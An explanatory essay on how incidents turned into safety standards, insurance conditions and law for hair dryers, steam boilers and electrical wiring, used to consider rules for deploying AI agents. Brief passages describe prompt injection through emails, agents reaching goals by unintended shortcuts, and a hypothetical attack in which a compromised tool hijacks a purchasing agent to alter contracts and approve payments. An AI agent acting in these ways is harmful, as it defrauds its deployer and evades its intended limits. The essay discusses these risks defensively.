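# How safety standards for deployed AI agents might grow out of incidents, as boiler, electrical and product standards did

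## How a safety practice becomes a standard, an insurance condition and a law

Many of the safety rules that now bind manufacturers and builders began as private documents that engineers, insurers or trade bodies wrote after accidents. Firms followed them by choice or because a customer or an insurer insisted, and governments later gave them legal force, sometimes after decades. Steam boilers and electrical wiring are the best-known cases. Companies now use AI agents for purchasing, customer service and software work, and some insurers and researchers want rules for deploying them to develop in the same way.

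### The hair dryer, from accident to federal rule

Hair dryers are a small-scale example of the whole process. Most contain an open heating coil, which is in effect a bare live wire. If the dryer falls into a bath, current can pass through the water and kill the bather or anyone who reaches in to retrieve it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) collected reports of these deaths. CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011) reports 110 from 1980 through 1986, nearly 16 a year.

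In 1985 Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private testing organisation that insurers helped to found, added a requirement to UL 859, its standard for such appliances. From October 1987, a dryer had to protect the user if it fell into water while plugged in but switched off. Reported deaths dropped to just under ten a year. From January 1991 the protection had to work with the switch on as well. Manufacturers complied by fitting a bulky plug containing a circuit interrupter, which senses stray current and cuts the power in a fraction of a second. CPSC received reports of 12 deaths from 1991 through 1997, and of three in the next ten years. The standard probably caused most of the decline, since deaths kept falling as older dryers wore out. But protected wall outlets also prevent these deaths, and we can't tell from death counts alone how much each contributed.

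UL 859 remained voluntary throughout these years. In 2002 CPSC's head of compliance warned makers and importers that staff would treat an unprotected dryer as a "substantial product hazard", and in 2011 the Commission made that view a rule. By then, the Commission estimated, more than 95 percent of the dryers on sale already complied. The legal requirement came 26 years after UL's first revision and affected only the remaining few percent. Congress had required this order in the 2008 statute behind the rule, which lets CPSC act only where a voluntary standard already covers the hazard, has reduced injuries and has won substantial compliance, and where anyone can readily observe whether a product has the feature.

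### The terms, and how they apply to AI agents

An *incident* is an event in which a technology caused harm, such as a death when a hair dryer falls into a bath. A *near miss* could have caused harm but did not, as when the dryer falls in and someone unplugs it in time. A *practitioner norm* is a precaution that people in a trade come to expect of one another before anyone requires it, as when electricians routinely fit a protected outlet beside a sink. A *standard* is an agreed precaution written down as requirements against which others can check a product or practice. A *code* is a standard drafted so that a government can adopt it as law. Building codes are a familiar example, and *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) notes that state and local governments typically adopt some version of a model code. *Certification* is an outside body's statement that a product or organisation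 meets a standard. For electrical products the trade calls this *listing*, and the laboratory's mark on the dryer shows it.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps and acts through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) similarly describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus the software that equips it with tools. It seeks advice only on agents whose actions cause lasting changes outside the agent system, which excludes chatbots that only answer questions. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts an agent to work, such as a bank. A different firm usually develops the underlying model, and often a third company builds the agent on top of it.

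The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) makes the same distinction between incidents and near misses for AI. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm and classes near misses as "AI hazards". It counts financial loss as harm to property, so an agent that pays a forged invoice has caused an incident, but if a clerk stops the payment in time, the event is a near miss. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps these definitions and proposes 29 items for reports of either kind of event, seven of them mandatory, so that authorities in different countries can learn from each other's cases.

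The most likely practitioner norm for agents is *least privilege*, which means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. NIST observed in January 2026 that organisations had begun to apply this old principle of computer security to their agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarises the replies to NIST's request for information, lists least privilege together with isolation and sandboxing, which means running an agent in an enclosed environment so that its mistakes cannot easily spread. Such filings are better evidence of what firms think others should do than of what the firms do themselves.

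### Four ways a voluntary standard acquires force

A voluntary standard does not bind a firm until someone with power over it, such as a buyer, insurer, court or government, requires the firm to follow it.

Buyers played an early part in the hair dryer case. Shortly before the 1991 requirement took effect, CPSC's *Some New Hair Dryers Offer Improved Electrocution Protection When Immersed In Water* advised shoppers to look for the new plug and a recognised laboratory's certification mark. One shopper has little influence, but a customer as large as the US government can write a standard into its contracts. In Circular A-119, the White House Office of Management and Budget directs federal agencies to minimise their reliance on standards unique to government and advises them on checking conformity when they buy. A private standard can thus become a condition of federal business without a vote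 in Congress, though only for sellers who want that business.

An insurer can refuse to cover a firm that ignores a standard, or can make compliance a condition of paying claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from computer security, where a lapsed or misrepresented certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, can start a dispute over whether a cyber policy pays. Trout and two co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a standard for AI agents and has an interest in such standards mattering. The more a firm needs cover, the more pressure an insurer can put on it to comply. A family that wants a mortgage must insure the house, so the insurer's terms are almost as binding as law, whereas a company that can do without a policy may decline it.

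Courts come in after the harm. An injured person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant fell short of its *duty of care*, the precautions the law expects of a reasonable person or firm. American courts often reason along the lines of the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. It treats the omission of a precaution as negligent if

B < ΔP × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, ΔP the reduction in the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a firm runs a 4 percent risk each year of causing a $1 million loss, and a safeguard costing $10,000 a year would halve that risk. The safeguard prevents $20,000 of loss a year on average, so a firm that skips it has been careless by this test.

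In a real case nobody knows these numbers precisely, and a recognised standard helps by showing a judge or jury what precautions people in the field considered practicable, though it seldom decides the case. Trout and colleagues expect that under US common law a certificate will almost never settle a negligence case by itself, and that the records a firm accumulates while earning it will help the defence more. A standard that satisfies customers may also have little influence in court. Trout and colleagues add that US courts deciding what counts as reasonable cybersecurity rarely refer to ISO 27001 and use NIST's framework instead, probably because it is free and comes from a government body.

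Finally, a government can make a private standard legally binding by naming it in a law or regulation. This is *adoption by reference*, which American lawyers usually call "incorporation". The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Incorporation by Reference* (2012) gives two reasons for the practice: it keeps the federal rulebook shorter, and it lets agencies draw on the expertise of private standards bodies. The hair dryer rule, for example, refers to section 5 of UL 859, tenth edition, as revised through June 3, 2010, and to a matching section of UL's standard for salon equipment, rather than setting out the electrical engineering itself. One drawback is that even if UL improves its standard, the law stays with the named edition until the agency amends the rule. Another is that people may have to pay to read a rule that binds them, since standards bodies generally hold copyright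 in their texts and sell them.

The effect of adopting a standard into law depends on where and how the law refers to it, as Emily Bremer of the Administrative Conference explained in an interview in ASTM's *Standards, Regulations and Incorporation by Reference*. Under CPSC's rule, for example, manufacturers need not test or certify their dryers, but a dryer without the protection counts as a substantial product hazard. The authorities must therefore turn such a dryer away at the border, according to CPSC's *Hand Supported Hair Dryers*. They have also seized and destroyed whole shipments.

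### Underwriting and moral hazard

*Underwriting* is an insurer's process of deciding whom to cover, on what conditions and at what price. It matters for safety because insurance alone can make people less careful. Suppose the firm with the $10,000 safeguard buys full cover at a fixed premium. The safeguard costs the same as before, but the $20,000 it saves on average now goes to the insurer, so the firm no longer has a financial reason to install it. This weakening of care is called *moral hazard*, and it requires no dishonesty. Trout (2025) adds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the hazard grows with the amount of cover.

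Insurers have several remedies. They can leave part of each loss with the customer through a deductible, set the premium according to the individual risk, monitor the customer's conduct, require particular precautions, or refuse a claim when the customer has broken the terms. Most of these depend on knowing what the customer does, so an insurer may want to inspect what it covers. In the example, the insurer could take $15,000 off the premium of any firm that has the safeguard. After the firm paid for the safeguard, it and the insurer would each be $5,000 better off. An inspection that cost more than their combined gain of $10,000 would not be worthwhile. A standard with certification reduces this problem because several insurers and customers can rely on one inspection.

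Whether insurance makes the world safer on balance has long been disputed. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers are sometimes better placed than government to gather the relevant information and create the right incentives. Trout, who is sympathetic to the idea, also lists ways insurers have failed. They have underpriced risks to win market share, failed to coordinate with one another, and even encouraged customers to treat safety requirements as a formality or hide information. Insurance reduces harm only where insurers' efforts to prevent it outweigh the moral hazard their policies create. Trout sees the most room for this in catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customer, and much less in small risks and product accidents, where market pressure already discourages carelessness to some degree.

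An insurer can do none of this for a risk it has not noticed. A policy may explicitly cover a risk, which is *affirmative coverage*, or rule it out with an *exclusion*. If it does neither, the insurer may have to pay for a loss it never priced or asked about. This is *silent coverage*, and it leaves moral hazard unchecked. Insurers also fear *correlated losses*, which have a shared cause and strike many policyholders at once. Insurance ordinarily works by spreading risk over many customers, which offers little protection against such losses.

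### Rules for building and rules for operating

Before the 1991 change, CPSC recommended hair dryers with the protective plug, told households to have protected outlets installed in bathrooms and kitchens, and warned people never to use a dryer where it could touch water. The plug belongs to the construction of the product, the outlet to its installation, and the warning to its operation.

The difference matters most to whoever has to check. A laboratory can test one dryer and know what to expect of the next million, as long as the factory keeps to the design. Somebody has to visit each bathroom to check the outlets, and nobody can watch every user. Moving a precaution into the product is therefore a considerable gain. The dryer's block-shaped plug contains much the same kind of interrupter as a protected outlet, so the protection goes with the dryer into houses with old wiring.

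AI agents raise some questions of construction, which developers have to work on. A model may follow malicious instructions planted in an email it reads (prompt injection), or reach its goal by a shortcut its developer never intended. But deployment mostly raises questions of installation and operation: what the agent may access, which actions need a person's approval, who monitors it and how to undo what it has done. One of the five topics in NIST's request was limiting, changing and monitoring the environment in which an agent acts, including ways to roll back unwanted actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six national cyber agencies, likewise separates advice on designing and developing agents, chiefly for developers, from advice on deploying and operating them, chiefly for vendors and operators.

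One of their hypothetical cases shows why the second group matters. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent appears to have taken every action. A better model might have resisted some of this, but an agent allowed to draft payments and not to approve them could not have paid the attacker, whatever model it ran on.

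An insurer could learn little about the risk of a deployed agent from a certificate for its model, because the risk also depends on the agent's permissions. Two firms can run the same model, one with read access to a single folder and the other with authority to move money. An outsider can't see this difference, and either firm can change the permissions the day after an inspection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the relevant standards as immature and advise organisations to confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Precautions such as least privilege are nonetheless spreading, as precautions did in older trades before any law required them. Which conditions let norms that grow out of incidents become binding codes, and does the deployment of AI agents meet them?

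## Steam boiler explosions and the ASME boiler code

The U.S. federal government first paid for research into boiler explosions in 1830, but the model code that states went on to adopt did not come out until 1915. Between those dates, Congress passed two safety laws for steamboats, and a private insurer built a business inspecting boilers in mills and factories, which neither law covered.

A boiler is a closed metal vessel that makes steam under pressure. The water inside is hotter than its ordinary boiling point, so when the shell tears, much of the water turns to steam at once and can throw the boiler through a wall. The earliest engines were fairly safe because they used little pressure. The historian Bartrip notes in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch (psi) and seldom exploded. After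 1800 engineers went above 30 psi because it was more economical, often with boilers too weak for the pressure and attendants who did not understand them.

### The Franklin Institute and the steamboat laws

In February 1830 a boiler on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* burst at Memphis and killed about sixty people. Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to look into the causes of such accidents. Ingham offered money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, which had begun its own inquiry but could not afford experiments. The Institute asked for about $1,500. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the federal government had never before funded private research.

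Steam engineers had several theories about why boilers exploded, and the Institute's team, led by the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache, tested them. Some engineers thought that water reaching an overheated boiler flashed into steam so fast that the shell burst. When the team injected water into a hot boiler, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added. They also disproved the idea that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and that the hydrogen then exploded. In a quarry outside Philadelphia, they made a test boiler explode by raising the pressure gradually, although many steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure was dangerous.

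The Institute reported in 1836 and recommended inspection, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. Congress did not act until after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing more than 150 people. It then passed the first federal safety regulation, which required two inspections a year but gave inspectors no criteria to apply. Inspectors' only pay for the work was $5 a visit from the boat's owner. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. The law also made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not afford damages.

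A second law, in 1852, created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors the government paid. Every year they had to give each boiler a hydrostatic test, filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its working pressure, which the law capped at 110 psi. This is much safer than testing with steam, since cold water stores little energy and a weak boiler will usually just leak. The law also required iron plate stamped according to its quality and a safety valve in a locked case, and it let inspectors license engineers and pilots. Western shipowners, unlike many in the east, had wanted a better inspection system, as long as the government paid for it.

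Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, dispute the historian John Burke's older account that federal regulation fixed the failures of an unregulated industry. Using estimates of how many people travelled on the western rivers and how far, they find that explosions per million person-miles had already fallen from 0.022 in 1835 to 0.008 in 1852, as pumps, gauges and boiler parts improved. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. After the 1852 law, the rate dropped to 0.002 in 1853, when the earlier trend would have put it near 0.0095. By 1860 the trend alone would have brought the rate down to 0.0037, but the actual rate was still about 0.002.

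On these figures, the second law prevented more than three-quarters of the explosions otherwise expected in 1853, but only about 40 percent of those expected in 1860. The estimate rests on eight years of data after the law, and another explanation is hard to rule out. Just before 1852, many boats added a separate pump that kept feeding water to the boiler at the dock, where most explosions happened. Still, inspection made a measurable difference under the second law, once inspectors had a definite test to apply and did not depend on the owner for their pay.

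The Institute's findings also spread slowly. It printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and most people on the rivers probably had little chance to learn of the findings until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued long extracts in an edition of 10,000.

### Hartford and the business of inspection

In 1857 a group of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, formed the Polytechnic Club to discuss science in everyday life, and they often talked about boilers. At the time, almost one American boiler exploded every four days, according to HSB, the insurer that some of the members later founded. Mill owners tended to assume that a boiler would explode sooner or later and kill a worker or two. The club's idea was to sell insurance and inspection together. Insurance would give an owner a reason to accept an inspector, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect properly because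 it would pay for any mistake.

On April 27, 1865, three of the four boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi with more than 2,200 people aboard. Estimates of the dead range from about 1,500 to more than 1,800. The 1852 law was meant to protect passenger steamboats like the *Sultana*, but inspection had not made the worst accidents impossible. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866. It combined safety work with insurance, as the Steam Boiler Assurance Company had done in Manchester, England, since 1859, although the Hartford company's history presents the combination as entirely new.

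An early monthly report in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* records that Hartford's inspectors made 180 visits in one February. They examined 332 boilers, 84 of them from the inside, and pressure-tested 18. They found 226 defects and rated 26 as dangerous. Most of the defects were signs of wear or neglect, such as blistered and burned plates, corrosion, cracks, mineral scale, and broken water gauges. A boiler in bad enough condition could not be insured. *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, by the California boiler official Cook, reports that from 1866 to 1920 the company's inspectors recorded nearly 5.5 million defects, rated about 604,000 of them dangerous, and condemned almost 30,000 boilers.

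In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and 271 steam users founded an association in Manchester, later called the Manchester Steam Users' Association. It inspected members' boilers but did not insure them, and members paid a £2 joining fee and 30 shillings per boiler each year. Fairbairn wanted to reduce explosions and remove "any pretence for Government inspection". The inspectors only gave advice, and some steam users stayed away because the association lost nothing if a boiler it had passed blew up. Insurers then set up in competition. The association at first refused to offer insurance because it feared moral hazard, but it lost so much business that in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it inspected.

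In Britain, steam users often took out a policy for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, just to get a cheap inspection. An insurer with so little at stake sometimes decided that the boiler was not worth a visit. HSB's history does not give the share of premiums that Hartford spent on inspectors, but the British habit suggests that some customers were mainly buying inspection.

A bigger weakness was that private inspection was voluntary. In 1870 private inspectors examined fewer than 20,000 of Britain's 100,000 or more boilers, and these probably belonged to the more careful firms. Owners disliked stopping production for an internal examination, so insurers had to drop the policy or settle for an external one. When a boiler failed inspection, the insurer could refuse to renew the policy but could not shut the boiler down. The chairman of one company told a parliamentary committee that defective boilers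 had stayed in use after his company rejected them, sometimes with disastrous results. Bartrip concludes that private inspection never brought explosions under control and almost certainly delayed government action.

Workers and their families suffered the worst losses. In July 1867 a boiler at the Fulton cotton mill in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, exploded and killed six people, including an eleven-year-old boy on his first day there. The coroner's jury heard that the boiler's maker had patched it three times in a year and a half and that the mill's engineer had expected it to blow up, but also that everything at the mill was first class. A professor of mechanics suggested that hydrogen and nitrous oxide had caught fire inside the boiler, although the Franklin Institute had refuted a similar theory some thirty years earlier. The jury found that the causes were unknown and that the owners were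 not to blame.

A Lancaster court later held the owners liable, which was unusual. Winpenny explains in *Mill Hands and Boilers* that when injured workers sued, owners generally argued that the workers' own negligence had contributed to the accident, and most of the workers got nothing. British workers were in no better position. "Nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion," a boilermaker told Parliament's committee in 1871. Owners who did not expect to pay for deaths had less reason to pay for inspection.

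### From Hartford's specifications to a national code

According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, Hartford also drew up boiler construction standards in 1888, and the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them the next year as its Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications. This gave boilermakers a common standard 23 years after Hartford's founding, but it had no legal force, and an owner who did not want insurance could ignore it.

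The first state boiler rules followed an explosion at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, on March 10, 1905. The factory was running on an old spare boiler while the newer one was out of service for maintenance. The old boiler exploded and shot up through three floors and the roof. The building collapsed, burning coals and broken gas pipes set the wreckage on fire, and 58 people died. Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body founded in 1880, credits ASME with assembling the board. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* credits the state, which is more plausible because the board wrote state law.

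Ohio, Michigan and some cities soon had their own rules. This was a nuisance and an expense for makers who sold across the country, because a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in the next. C. E. Gorton, who headed a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws, described a boiler that bore the stamps of 22 different authorities.

The proposal for a single national code came from within the industry. Edward Meier, who made it in 1911, was president of both ASME and a boiler company. John Stevens, who chaired the committee that wrote the code, had sat on the Massachusetts board. The other members included boilermakers, a steel producer, two professors and an insurance engineer, and a larger advisory group represented boiler users, railroads, insurers and threshing machine makers. The committee submitted its final report in February 1915, as the code's "1914 edition". To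 prevent undue hardship, it told ASME's council, it had avoided "departing too widely from present practice". The code therefore required little that a good maker was not already doing. The committee also wanted a permanent successor to revise the rules and hear from interested parties at least every two years.

Some boiler makers objected to limits on steam pressure, and some engineers found the code too complicated or too much like regulation. Railroad managers wanted separate inspection rules for locomotives. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, complained to ASME in 1914 about its support for state control of boiler design and accused the society of trying to sabotage his company and others.

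### A rule that an inspector could check

The code centres on a formula, derived from simple mechanics, for the highest pressure at which a boiler may work. In a ring of the shell one inch long with inside radius R, steam at pressure P pushes the two halves apart with a force of P × 2R. Two strips of metal, one on each side, hold the halves together. If the plate has thickness t and tensile strength TS (the stress at which it breaks), the strips can resist a force of 2 × TS × t. The ring therefore bursts when P reaches TS × t ÷ R.

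Two corrections turn this into a rule for real boilers. Rivet holes weaken the plate along a seam, so the code multiplies by the joint efficiency E, which is the strength of the seam as a fraction of the strength of solid plate. It then divides by a factor of safety, FS, to leave a margin for wear and error:

P = (TS × t × E) ÷ (R × FS)

The 1914 edition, which the California Industrial Accident Commission reprinted in full in its *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916), bases the allowed pressure on these same five quantities and sets the factor of safety at 5 for new boilers. A shell with half-inch plate, a plate strength of 55,000 psi, a joint efficiency of 0.8 and an inside radius of 30 inches should burst at about 733 psi, so it may work at up to about 147 psi.

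An inspector could establish every number in the formula at the boiler. He read the strength from a stamp on the plate, measured the thickness and radius, and calculated the efficiency of a joint from the size and spacing of its rivets, using the method in the code's appendix. If insulation hid the rivets, California's draft orders required the owner to remove enough of it at the first inspection for the inspector to see them. Regardless of their opinion of the owner, two competent inspectors who examined the same boiler should have arrived at nearly the same pressure.

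The formula was valid only if the seam was sound, and in many older boilers an inspector had no way to tell. In a lap seam, one edge of the plate overlaps the other, and rivets pass through both. This leaves the shell slightly out of round. Each rise in pressure pushes the shell toward a true circle and bends the plate slightly beside the overlap, and years of bending can start a crack. The crack tends to form where one plate covers the other, so it can't be seen from inside or outside. A pressure test might not find it either. The engineer Robert Thurston, who blew up boilers in experiments around 1871, showed that a boiler could explode at a lower pressure than it had withstood in the hydrostatic test.

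The code required a butt joint along the length of any new shell more than 36 inches across. In a butt joint, the edges of the plate meet without overlapping, and the maker rivets one strap over the join on the inside and another on the outside, so the shell stays round. Smaller shells could still have lap seams, but only at pressures up to 100 psi.

Thousands of lap-seam boilers were already in use, and no state was going to scrap them all. California instead raised the required factor of safety with age, from 4.5 for a newer boiler to 5.5 for one more than twenty years old. For a shell calculated to burst at 733 psi, the maximum allowed pressure would fall from 163 psi to 133 psi as the boiler aged.

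Operation was harder to control than construction. British attendants were known to put bricks on the safety valve to get more pressure. California's draft orders prohibited tampering with the valve and required owners to display a certificate of the allowed pressure under glass in the boiler room, where anyone could compare it with the gauge. This made abuse easier to notice but did not prevent it.

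### How the states adopted the code

California adopted the code less than two years after its publication. A 1913 law on workers' compensation and safety had given the state's Industrial Accident Commission the power to set safety standards, so the legislature did not need to debate technical details. The commission appointed two committees, one in San Francisco and one in Los Angeles, with members from boilermakers, large users such as Standard Oil, the cities, the unions and Hartford Steam Boiler. They drafted the boiler safety orders in 1915 and 1916. The orders took effect on January 1, 1917, after public hearings that changed little.

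One clause made the 1914 code part of the orders, changing only the rules for existing boilers. Under the draft, a new boiler without ASME's stamp could still go into service, but two inspectors had to examine it jointly and apply a factor of safety of at least 6. For the shell in the example, that would cut the allowed pressure from 147 psi to 122 psi.

The California commission exempted boilers from its own inspections if an authorised insurer inspected them, as long as the insurer's rules matched the state's, its inspectors passed a state examination, and it sent in a report of each annual inspection within 21 days. Insurers also had to tell the commission immediately when they refused or cancelled cover for a boiler, and why. The commission could then order the boiler to stop, whereas under the British system a boiler that no insurer would cover could keep operating.

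Boilermakers in the west had worried that a national code would make them lose their market to eastern firms. According to Cook, the leading Californian maker built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, at 30 percent lower cost. The First World War may explain some of the orders. But a maker who can build one design for every state can also make it in larger numbers, which should lower the cost.

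State rules for old boilers took longer to become uniform. A 1921 table that Cook reproduces gives a factor of safety of 5.5 for a second-hand lap-seam boiler in California and 8 in Massachusetts. The shell with a bursting pressure of 733 psi could therefore work at up to 133 psi in California but only 92 psi in Massachusetts.

Inspectors also differed, so a state might accept the code and still distrust another state's inspections. In 1919 boiler officials from eight states, six cities and a Pennsylvania county formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Its early leader C. O. Myers described its aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". By 1924 the Board had commissioned 338 inspectors, and 20,000 boilers bore its stamp. ASME continued to write the rules, and the states kept the power to enforce them. Eventually 49 of the 50 states adopted parts of the code,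 which had grown from 114 small pages to more than 16,000 large ones by 2001, according to ASME.

### Why explosions became rarer

Boiler explosions in the United States became more numerous for decades after Hartford began its work. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in March 1881 that the company had counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people. ASME's history gives 159 explosions for the same year. Hartford counted 365 in 1897. In the early 1900s, there were between 300 and 400 explosions a year, and they killed 400 to 500 people annually.

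Private inspection and a voluntary specification together had not brought the number of deaths down, but inspection may still have helped. The country had far more boilers by 1900 and ran them at higher pressures. The typical pressure for an engine rose from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890. The risk per boiler may well have been falling throughout this period.

These counts stop before 1915, so they don't measure the code's effect. ASME says equipment built to its code has an outstanding safety record. That may be true, but ASME publishes the code, and a good record could also be partly due to better steel and, later, welded construction.

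Britain is a useful comparison because it had neither a mandatory code nor compulsory inspection of factory boilers. Explosions there killed an average of 71 people a year in the 1860s but only around 30 a year by the mid-1880s, although the country was using many more boilers. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 only required owners to report explosions and let the Board of Trade investigate them, and deaths had been falling since about 1870. Bartrip points to technical changes such as stronger boiler ends, machine riveting and, above all, the use of mild steel in place of wrought iron from 1865. He also gives some credit to private inspection, better medical care, more careful managers, and an 1880 law that made it easier for workers to sue their employers. He does not divide the credit among these causes, and probably could not from the available evidence.

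Evidence from river steamboats and British factories suggests that better boilers would have reduced the risk considerably without any law. The steamboat evidence also suggests that compulsory inspection reduced it further and sooner. The two causes partly overlap, because an insurer that had catalogued thousands of defects could tell makers what to change, as Hartford did in its specifications. Compulsion probably mattered most for owners who bought cheap boilers, ran them too hard and never asked for an inspector.

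### ASME v. Hydrolevel

Parker's 1914 complaint of sabotage may have been unfair, but something similar did happen to another company, Hydrolevel, in 1971. By then the code was law in most states, and a product that did not meet it was very hard to sell. The US Supreme Court set out the facts in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982).

A heating boiler needs a device that shuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades with a float that fell with the water. Its new rival, Hydrolevel, used a fixed probe. Boiling water surges up and down, so Hydrolevel added a short time delay to keep brief dips from shutting off the boiler. Early in 1971 the Brooklyn Union Gas Company, an important customer, switched to Hydrolevel.

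John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive vice president of Hartford Steam Boiler. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to invite a no. ASME's staff referred the letter to Hardin as the subcommittee's chairman. He treated his reply as an "unofficial communication", which let him write it without consulting the rest of the subcommittee. He wrote that with a delay there could be no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's letterhead.

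The reasoning was bad, since a probe mounted slightly higher would allow for the delay. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen now told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the ASME code. After Hydrolevel complained, ASME wrote in June 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers remained wary. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except its lawsuit, for salvage value.

The other defendants settled, and the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law. James and Hardin had been serving their employers and not the society, but customers believed the letter because it appeared to come from ASME, and the majority thought that was enough to make ASME liable. The majority also reasoned that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuse, and that holding it liable only for acts it had approved would encourage it to know as little as possible about what its volunteers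 did. Justice Powell, in dissent, feared that triple damages could ruin nonprofit bodies and that ASME might stop answering questions about its codes.

Most of the people who knew enough about fuel cutoffs to interpret the rule sold or insured them. In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive urged the company to keep James on, citing his skill in getting code committees to "legislate" in favour of its products. ASME introduced new procedures in response to the lawsuit, but it still relied on volunteers from industry for much of its work.

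## Electrical fires, the National Electrical Code and Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers wrote rules for electric lighting about two years after Edison's first successful bulb, and a national code followed in 1897. Insurers had to pay when bad wiring burned down a mill. Boiler rules took far longer, partly because workers injured by boilers could seldom get compensation.

### The insurers' rules of 1881

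Early electric lighting could start a fire in several ways. Arc lamps produced light from a continuous spark between two carbon rods, and hot particles of carbon could fall onto whatever was below. Wires too thin for the current overheated. Where insulation failed, current could jump to another wire or a pipe.

*125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021) reports that the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, a group of insurers, found electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills it insured. Earley, who was secretary of the National Electrical Code's committee for 30 years, writes that without a standard, electricians made up their own rules as they worked and rarely agreed with one another.

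On October 19, 1881, the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, adopted seven rules, which Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999) reprints in full. Wires had to have 50 percent more conductivity than the lamps were calculated to need. They had to be placed where an inspector could easily see them, at least 2½ inches apart for incandescent lamps and 8 inches apart for arc lamps. Arc lamps needed glass globes closed at the bottom, and a building that took its current from outside needed a shut-off at the entrance. Anyone who wanted electric light had to apply to the Board and enclose three feet of the proposed wire, with an electrician's certificate of how much current it could carry.

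New York's first central generating station, on Pearl Street, did not open until the following year. The insurers could act this early because they needed no new law. They already insured the buildings and could make following the rules a condition of coverage.

### How the rules came to conflict

The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national body, adopted New York's rules in 1882, and Boston's insurers issued a similar set a month later. The National Electric Light Association, the lighting companies' trade body, also wrote rules. In August 1890 it met representatives of 14 insurance organisations at Cape May, New Jersey, where they founded a joint bureau. The bureau's committee compiled a single code the next year, and insurers' associations across the country generally accepted it.

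This agreement lapsed because the bureau's president never called another meeting. The insurers kept amending the rules without the electrical companies, and in 1893 an association of their inspectors published a "National Code". William Brophy, a Boston wiring official who represented the lighting companies, gave this account in March 1896 at the first meeting of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules.

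A booklet printed for the conference compared five codes, two of them English and three American. The American codes were those of the National Board, the lighting association and the Factory Mutuals. Earley counts five incompatible American codes by 1896, but that number may come from the booklet. Cities had requirements too, and five bureaus judged electrical work in New York City alone.

The wiring rules were expensive to follow. C. H. Wilmerding, the lighting association's president, complained that power companies often had to throw out large stocks of material because it no longer met the rules. Because the rules varied from place to place, manufacturers could not easily design one product for the whole country, and nobody could write a training manual that was right everywhere. Alfred Stone, representing the architects, said many people would have wired their buildings if the rules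 had not made concealed wiring so expensive. The wires had to run in insulating tubes, and builders had only two or three patented products to choose from.

The codes also set different safety limits. For a thick wire known as No. 0000, the lighting association and the Factory Mutuals allowed 175 amperes, and the National Board allowed 218.

### The conference of March 1896

Twenty-two men attended the two-day meeting in ASME's hall in New York. They came from insurers, lighting, telegraph and telephone companies, street railways, General Electric and Westinghouse, and from the professional bodies of architects, electrical engineers and fire engineers. Inspectors from Philadelphia and Pittsburgh came as advisers.

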